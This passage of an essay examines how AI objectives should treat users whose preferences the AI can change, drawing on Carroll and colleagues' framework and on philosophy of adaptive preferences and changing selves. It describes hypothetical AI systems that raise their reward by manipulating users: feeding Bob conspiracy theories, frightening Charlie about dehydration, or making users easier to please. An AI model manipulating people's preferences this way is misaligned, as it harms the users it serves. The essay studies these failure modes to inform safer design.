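This averaging can produce unwelcome results. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, 40% of people like Bob would become conspiracy theorists without any AI. Showing conspiracy theories then scores 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, while doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. The AI would therefore show conspiracy theories to all of them, including the 60% who would never have believed any. With these payoffs, showing conspiracy theories scores higher whenever more than about 35% of people would become conspiracy theorists without the AI.

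Derek's case shows a different problem. Without the AI, he would remain an ambitious man who doesn't write poetry. His baseline preferences therefore rate the poet's life highly at every step, and the AI keeps him in it for good. Once he is living that life, he rates it −10 per step, but the objective ignores this rating. The AI gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but it gives him a life that his baseline self wants and that makes him unhappy.

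Not everyone will agree that the AI has wronged Derek, who wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as undesirable but say that readers may object to their verdicts.

In a third case, the AI achieves its goal by changing the user's preferences. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him aim for three by frightening him about dehydration. He then drinks two, which raises his score under his original preferences from −1 to 0. His score under his new preferences is −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. Natural-shifts reward is higher if the AI frightens him, because it counts only the score under his original preferences.

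Carroll and colleagues group Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective with natural-shifts reward, but the two would treat Charlie differently. A path-specific objective holds the user state at its baseline both when predicting what will happen and when rating it. The AI would calculate that Charlie still aims for two units and drinks one, so it would gain nothing by frightening him. Natural-shifts reward uses the baseline user's ratings but predicts the real user's behaviour, so the AI could still gain by changing that behaviour.

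### Forbidding influence

Constrained real-time reward blocks every such route by ruling out any policy that alters the natural reward evolution. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

How strict this is depends on what the designer includes in the user state. Carroll and colleagues define it broadly, as anything that affects how a person rates the AI's actions, including beliefs and emotions. On that definition, a weather forecast that makes someone want an umbrella is forbidden influence. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief should usually not count as a change in the reward function. But a designer who separates belief changes from reward changes needs another rule to stop the AI from raising its score by misleading people.

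The constraint also preserves the effects of whatever the designer defines as inaction. In the paper's clickbait example, a feed can show news or clickbait, and clickbait leaves users disillusioned with it. Carroll and colleagues treat news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait had been the default, the natural course would have been disillusionment. The constraint would then have stopped the feed from switching to news, because restoring users' trust would have counted as influence.

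### A veto for every possible self

The *Pareto rule*, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, permits influence that every possible version of the user would accept. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every user state θ that some policy could produce,

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another. The rule never compares one version's ratings with another's, so it avoids the assumption that caused trouble for real-time reward.

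Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could talk them into either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all rank staying stuck as the worst outcome. The Pareto rule therefore permits the AI to encourage either career, though it doesn't determine which.

Bob's case is more typical. Any exposure to conspiracy theories lowers the natural Bob's total, so his veto rules out everything except inaction. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline against which the options are compared.

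The rule gives a veto to every version of the user that the AI *could* produce, including by manipulation, even if that version will probably never exist. Suppose a tutoring system could make a pupil despise mathematics. The pupil would then prefer no lessons, so the rule forbids teaching, even if the tutor would never make the pupil feel that way. The rule therefore tends to permit less as AI systems become more persuasive, because they can produce more versions of the user, and each has a veto.

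The rule is too permissive in Charlie's case. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so none of them vetoes the plan to frighten him. Their reward functions rate only how much he drinks, so no version can object to being frightened into a new target. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions in their framework rate the AI's actions and their results in the world, but not the change from one set of preferences to another, so people can express a view about being changed only indirectly. They suggest letting reward functions rate such changes explicitly, which would give Charlie a way to object.

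### Is there a ninth objective?

Carroll and colleagues also have an argument that covers objectives beyond these eight. It uses the example that supplied Bob's missing payoffs. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. The numbers and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to show Bob conspiracy theories, and no formula that uses only the numbers can produce both results.

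Real-time reward leads the AI to push both of them, and natural-shifts reward leads it to leave both alone. A designer could get around the argument by including information that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the AI's claims are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends on leaving such information out, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social media feed. Their doubt seems right in practice, but objectives could still do well in narrower settings, where a designer can specify in advance what counts as a fair way to change someone.

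Another suggestion is to treat θ as part of the situation and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any objective the designer chooses, if necessary by recording the whole history, but the designer still has to choose one. Rating each step by the user's state at the time gives real-time reward, and an AI that maximizes real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

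They also defend their unrealistic assumptions. Real designers would have to learn people's reward functions and how these change, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. A toy example is enough to show that an objective can fail, though not how often it would fail with real people, and Carroll and colleagues chose the payoffs in their examples because they seemed plausible. They admit that inaction is hard to define in practice and recommend extra caution where this is especially hard.

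### Responses since 2024

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) challenges the idea that a designer can treat every change in someone's answers as a change in preferences. It examines moral judgements that shift over time and finds that people seem to change for different reasons. Some appear to have revised their reasoning, and the paper argues that an AI should follow such changes but may need to ignore others. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method infers from their feedback at the time. If someone answers carelessly one day, the method may infer a different reward function for that day, and the person's self on that day would then get a veto under the Pareto rule.

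A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, argues that preferences miss much of the meaning of human values and that a single scale of utility ignores values that people can't weigh against each other. All eight objectives use such a scale for each version of the user. If Derek can't say how much happiness his poetry is worth, even his own ratings would not be well defined.

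Kanwal and Tran respond to the Pareto rule, which they expect would often recommend inaction in practice. Their alternative lets the AI pursue an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One limit, which concerns *inner coherence*, caps the total conflict over time between layers of the person's preferences: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. An AI that helped someone earn more to support their family, but left them no time for the family, would add to this conflict.

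Another limit is *reflective endorsement*, which caps how much the person would wish, given their final preferences, that things had gone differently. This would exclude Derek's life if he ended it as an unhappy poet. It would not protect Bob on its own, because a committed conspiracy theorist would endorse everything that made him one, just as he does under final reward. His wants, goals and values might also agree with each other perfectly. Kanwal and Tran's separate limit on how far the AI may shift someone from a reference course would have to protect him, and that limit again requires a baseline.

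Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a whole society. In their model, each person's values move towards whatever suits current conditions, at a rate w. Each person also has an AI assistant that pulls them, with strength α, towards its picture of their values. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ, so it always lags behind. If conditions change at a steady speed v, people's values end up trailing behind those conditions by

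(1 + α/λ) × v/w.

Without the assistant's pull, the lag is v/w. It doubles when α and λ are both 0.1, the defaults in the simulations, and raising α to 0.5 makes it six times v/w. The assistant has no incentive to hold people back, but it does so by treating them as they recently were.

Users might not notice, because the gap between their values and the assistant's picture of those values settles at v/λ, however strong the pull is. People in the model reduce their use of an assistant only when this gap grows. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted and kept using them.

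The direction of these results follows almost directly from the assumptions that assistants pull people towards their past and that some set of values suits each period best. The lag's dependence on the ratio α/λ is more informative, since it means that an assistant that updates its picture of users quickly does much less harm. This is more hopeful than Carroll and colleagues' view of retraining because, in the model, experience outside conversations with the AI keeps pulling everyone towards values that suit their circumstances. An updated picture of a user therefore reflects some of what they have learned. Bob has no such outside pull while the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories, so an updated picture of him only reflects what the AI has already done to him.

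## Which self should judge a change of preference

In several of the eight objectives, one version of a user, often the one who would have existed without the AI, judges what happens to all the others. Philosophers have studied the same conflict between selves in people who change for other reasons, such as poverty, parenthood or moving abroad. Their cases cast doubt on every obvious choice of judge, including the self who was never influenced.

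### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls a preference that forms this way an *adaptive preference*. He uses it to question the utilitarian idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because it can't have them, yet a utilitarian would count no loss if someone barred it from the vineyard, because it no longer wants them.

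Elster draws two objections from this. The first is that if preferences adapted completely, every policy would satisfy them, so we could not use satisfaction to choose between policies. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, even though it no longer wanted them. The first objection is stronger for a feed that can change its users' tastes.

Elster finds fault with how the preference formed. In the preface to the 2016 edition, he contrasts the fox with a Stoic or a Buddhist who deliberately tries to want only what is available. The fox stopped wanting grapes because of a drive it was unaware of, not because it decided to. Yet the fox and the Buddhist could start with the same desire and end with the same indifference, so measuring how far each had moved from a baseline would not tell them apart.

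Martha Nussbaum also distrusts adaptive preferences, but for a different reason. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, reconstructs this view from Nussbaum's examples. Nussbaum spoke to women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has adapted too, but Nussbaum thinks that child is better off. She distinguishes the two cases with a list of central capabilities, things that every person should have the opportunity to do or be.

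Nussbaum accepts in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that her list goes against what many women have wanted for themselves. She limits the paternalism by asking governments to provide the opportunities on the list without making anyone use them. Terlazzo replies that this approach still shows too little respect for people who reject something on the list, because it treats their own view of a good life as a defect.

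Other philosophers argue that many adaptive preferences are rational. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what is available, and few people would call that a mistake. On this view, a preference should be judged by whether the person endorses it on reflection. It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can endorse foolish preferences after a moment's thought, but nobody can consider every alternative with full information.

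### A baseline with better conditions

Serene Khader's account is the most useful one for thinking about baselines. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (Khader, 2011), she rejects Elster's claim that adaptive preferences are irrational and unconscious. According to the definition quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

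- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- It formed under conditions that were bad for their basic flourishing.
- We do not think the person would have formed it under good conditions.

The last condition is also a counterfactual baseline, but AI researchers compare a user with someone who lived in the same circumstances without the AI, whereas Khader compares a person with someone who lived in better circumstances.

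The two baselines can disagree about the same influence. Suppose a girl lives in a town where girls leave school at 14, and she is content to do the same. An AI tutor gets her interested in chemistry, and she decides to stay in school. Without the tutor she would have left, so a penalty for departing from her natural preference shift would apply to the tutor. By Khader's standard, the tutor may have moved her closer to what she would have wanted in a better town.

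So a preference that no AI has influenced may still result from deprivation or other people's influence, but this does not give an AI company permission to correct it. Khader describes three ways outsiders wrongly conclude that someone's preferences are adaptive. They may mistake making the best of a bad situation for a real preference. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband would endanger her income and physical safety. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

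A company that relies on behavioural data could easily make the first mistake, because people's choices show only what they prefer among the options they have. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening may prefer the company of friends but have none nearby. Changing this person's preferences would not help, because they already want the right thing.

Evidence is mixed on how common adaptive preferences are. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds chose to continue in full-time education when they had the opportunity. It also cites David Clark's conclusion that studies of developing countries give only limited support to the idea that poor people adapt to poverty. A designer therefore can't assume that users' baseline preferences are unaffected by deprivation, or that poor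 users' preferences are mistaken.

Khader proposes that outsiders discuss a suspect preference with the people who hold it and work out together what should change. She starts from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, which these discussions make more specific. A reviewer of her book asks why we should call some of these preferences adaptive when the person has only chosen sensibly among bad options. In such cases, Khader recommends changing the person's conditions rather than the preference.

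### Parents and vampires

Adaptive preferences raise doubts about the earlier self, but there are also doubts about the later self after a *transformative experience*, which changes what a person values in ways they could not foresee. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done so say that they love it and that no human could understand why. The person can't find out what being a vampire is like without becoming one. The friends' enthusiasm may be a result of the change, so it is weak evidence that a human should want to become a vampire.

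Parenthood is a more ordinary example. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who prefers not to have children but knows that, if they adopted, they would probably come to love the child and prefer being a parent. He uses the case to examine *nudges*, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first.

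Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given good information and time to think. Paul and Sunstein later objected that if a government nudged the reluctant person into adopting a child, the new parent would be glad of it, but only because adopting had changed what they valued.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not exchange them for the healthy child she could have had instead. She would be glad she had not waited, but that is plainly a bad reason to conceive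 now.

Requiring a person to approve of the change both before and after it happens would block the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew gives a case where this remedy fails. The numbers measure how much a person values each life.

| Who is rating | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

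Every version of this person prefers being a parent. But becoming one would make them value their life at 12, whereas without children they would value it at 120, despite a slight regret. Pettigrew concludes that they should not adopt and that nobody should nudge them to.

The example is also a problem for Carroll and colleagues' Pareto rule, which permits influence if every possible version of the user prefers the result to inaction. Parenthood is rated higher in all three rows, so the rule would let an AI encourage this person to adopt. The rule doesn't compare one version's ratings with another's, so it ignores the fall from 120 to 12.

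### Choosing a judge

Sometimes it is clear which self should judge. In an example from Pettigrew, Erik loves roller coasters, and for an extra £50 his pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is 90. He will probably hate it by then, so his present enthusiasm is irrelevant. An AI that booked the trip based on a fixed record of his present tastes would be making an obvious mistake.

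Pettigrew doesn't think we can always defer to the later self in this way. If we did, we would have to accept any change that made our values easier to satisfy, however little we now cared for the result. It is hard to see what it would mean to value something if we were willing to abandon it whenever other values were easier to satisfy.

Another candidate is an *idealised self*, who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning. But designers have to decide what counts as an error. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and refuses to raise it to £200 because they care little about their life after retirement. The idealised self pays the £200 if such indifference is irrational, but may still refuse if it is only an unusual preference. Pettigrew argues that a government should nearly always use the person's own idea of rationality, except where misleading evidence has produced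 it.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) makes a related objection. Calm, unhurried reflection is a common ideal, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. So choosing the conditions for an idealised self requires already knowing how the person wants to make decisions. The organisers of deliberative polls face a similar choice.

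### Weighing two selves

Pettigrew's own solution is for the current self to decide on behalf of all the past, present and future selves, using a weighted average of their ratings. He compares a person to a company whose chief executive changes over time.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to emigrate, which often changes people's values. They now rate staying at 6 and emigrating at 2. If they emigrated, they would come to rate staying at 1 and emigrating at 9. Let w be the weight of the present self and 1 − w the weight of the changed self. If we count both selves' ratings of both lives, the scores are:

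- staying: 6w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 5w
- emigrating: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Staying wins if 12w is more than 8, so the present self needs more than two thirds of the weight.

However, this calculation counts the changed self's low rating of staying, even though that self will never exist if the person stays. Pettigrew leaves such ratings out. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, likewise argues that when judging whether a life would be good for you, you should ignore what you would think of it if you lived differently. Without that rating, staying scores 6 whatever the weights are. Emigrating still scores 9 − 7w, because both selves would exist, one before the move and the other after it. Staying now scores higher if w is more than 3/7, or about 43%.

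If the two selves have equal weight, the decision depends entirely on whether we count the changed self's rating of staying.

| Whose ratings count | Staying | Emigrating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self only | 6 | 2 | Stay |
| Changed self only | 1 | 9 | Emigrate |
| Both equally, for both lives | 3.5 | 5.5 | Emigrate |
| Both equally, but only for lives they take part in | 6 | 5.5 | Stay |

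The self who would have developed anyway gives the same answer as the present self if the person's values would have stayed the same at home.

Bykvist's main example shows why it makes sense to ignore a self's rating of a life it would not lead. Someone knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single, so asking which choice they would regret doesn't help. But they can compare how they would feel about married life while married with how they would feel about single life while single.

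Leaving out such ratings also limits the influence of the selves that a persuasive AI could create. Pettigrew's rule doesn't give each of them the veto they have under the Pareto rule. The conspiracy theorist Bob could become would rate being left alone at −100, but Pettigrew's rule excludes this rating because that self would not exist if the AI left Bob alone.

However, the conspiracy theorist's rating of being shown conspiracy theories does count, because that option would create him. If we take one rating from each version of Bob, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w), where w is the natural Bob's weight. Leaving him alone scores higher only if the natural Bob has more than 45% of the weight. An AI that could make the changed Bob more enthusiastic would raise this threshold.

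Pettigrew accepts a similar result in a case about taste. One pill makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes them hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less. He would rather take the first pill and eat sorbet than take the second and eat chocolate, even though he would prefer chocolate after either pill. This seems right for desserts, but an AI that followed the same rule would have a reason to make its users easier to please, which baselines are supposed to prevent.

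### Setting the weights

The judgment then depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks we owe each of our selves some weight unless we find its values morally abhorrent. We may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for us, or to a future self whom our decision will particularly affect. Beyond what we owe, we may give less weight to selves we don't recognise as ourselves, much as people favour close relatives over strangers. This would offer some protection against a manipulative AI, because the more it changed someone, the less weight they could give to the person they would become.

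Pettigrew uses these weighted ratings to repair the test for nudges. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted average favours it both before and after the nudge. The person may set different weights at each time. In the case where every self prefers parenthood, he gives the present self three quarters of the weight. Adopting then scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for remaining without children, so the nudge correctly fails the test.

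The test has a more surprising result for the reluctant parent, who initially rates life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, while remaining childless scores 12. The government's nudge therefore passes the test, although Pettigrew began by saying that it did not seem legitimate. Because the future self rates parenthood so highly, the nudge would fail only if the present self had at least about 97% of the weight.

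Pettigrew also acknowledges that the answer can depend on how we describe the options. In one example, someone considers adopting a girl called Sophie, and their feelings about her being an introvert or an extrovert will change as they get to know her. Adopting scores 2 if we describe the outcome only as becoming Sophie's parent, but 0 if we also specify her temperament. Not adopting scores 1 under both descriptions. He proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. That is difficult for a person making one decision, and much harder for a company with millions of users.

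Someone else would also have to find out the weights. Pettigrew suggests using what people say and do, including how strongly they identify with the person they might become. Many people have never set any weights, and for them he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence of how they would set them. He concludes that the necessary knowledge is "hard to come by". An AI company might know more than a government about people's past choices, but its records would come partly from people it had already influenced.

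### How the change came about

Since no self is clearly the right judge, some philosophers examine the process of change instead. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work towards values they do not yet fully have. A student might take a music class because they suspect classical music is worth more than they can currently appreciate. The student's present tastes are a poor standard for judging the class, because the aim is to improve on them. But the student doesn't have to rely on a future self's approval either, because they already partly grasp the music's value and are working to understand it better.

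An AI tutor could support this kind of change by explaining a symphony and letting the student listen again. It could also flatter the student every time they listened to one. Both methods might produce the same enthusiasm and so move the student equally far from the baseline, but only the first would help them understand the music.

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts about AI, uses a related standard, judging the legitimacy of a change by how far the person can determine it for themselves. Ammann warns that AI could both cause illegitimate changes and prevent legitimate ones. A penalty for leaving the starting state addresses the first danger but makes the second worse.

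Franklin and colleagues consider how preferences change in terms of the user's own wishes. Besides meta-preferences, which concern what one wants to want, they include *preference-change preferences*, which concern how one's preferences should form. Someone might want to enjoy exercise but not want an app to achieve this by making them ashamed of their body. The app would satisfy their meta-preference but violate their preference-change preference.

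One possible standard comes from Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This standard would rule out manipulation and deliberately induced addiction but allow learning and deliberate character planning. It would also separate Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, from the Buddhist, who deliberately trains himself to want less. Comparing their preferences before and after the change could not separate them.

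Openness may be necessary, but it isn't enough, because a user can know that a system is influencing them and still be unable to resist it. In the experiments with the biased writing assistant, warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

### Influence that the user asked for

People often go to a tutor, a therapist or a companion because they want to change. Their request is good evidence of how they want to change, but it covers only some of the changes that may follow. A shy person who asks an AI companion to help them become more outgoing has not asked to become dependent on it. A baseline without the companion would count both changes as influence, so the designer would still need to know which one the user wanted.

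Requests can also conflict over time. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice bans unhealthy food, then later asks her AI assistant to disregard the ban and help her order fast food. Pettigrew describes a similar conflict without AI. Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

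Whether the earlier or the later Alice has more authority depends partly on how she changed her mind. If she had recovered from her illness and no longer needed the diet, her new request would deserve a good deal of respect. If the assistant had spent months soothing her worries because this raised her satisfaction, it would have partly caused the request. The two requests could have identical wording, so a system would need a record of its own influence to tell them apart.

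### When wishes about change also change

An AI that can shape preferences can also shape meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede this about their own proposal for recommenders, and Pettigrew makes the same objection to any theory that defers to higher-order preferences. Someone who now prefers life without children may also be glad to have that preference. After adopting, the same person may prefer parenthood and be glad of that preference too. Judging between these meta-preferences requires a third level of preferences, which may change along with the first two, and in principle this regress has no end.

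Pettigrew thinks few people have preferences beyond the third level. This makes the regress short, but the parent and the person without children could still disagree at every level they have.

He also questions why a higher-level preference should override a lower-level one. Suppose someone enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel. They could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel, or by giving up a snobbish wish. A recommender that automatically followed the meta-preference would be choosing the first option for them. Franklin and colleagues partly agree, and say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

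One practical reply is to ask people, before they start using the system, which changes they would welcome and which methods they would accept. The AI can't have directly shaped answers given before it was used. The company could also require an independent check before the AI helped to revise them. This would limit one system's influence, but it wouldn't show that the original answers were the user's own. The girl who expected to leave school at 14 might have asked her tutor not to make her ambitious. Her answers could also prevent her from changing later if nobody ever allowed her to revise them.

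Another reply is to stop looking for preferences that no one else has influenced. Most liberal philosophers accept that our values come partly from our families, friends and societies, and some say we are autonomous if we endorse our values after reflecting on how we acquired them. But Pettigrew points out that someone the government had nudged into parenthood could pass this test, because they might sincerely endorse both their new values and how they acquired them.

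He therefore bases his objection on power. He thinks it is wrong for a government to choose people's values for them when they have not settled how much their future selves should count, even if they would approve afterwards. He compares this to party propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life. A company whose companion app talks to a lonely person every day could be such an actor. Nobody would need to know what the person would have been like without the app to make this objection to the company.
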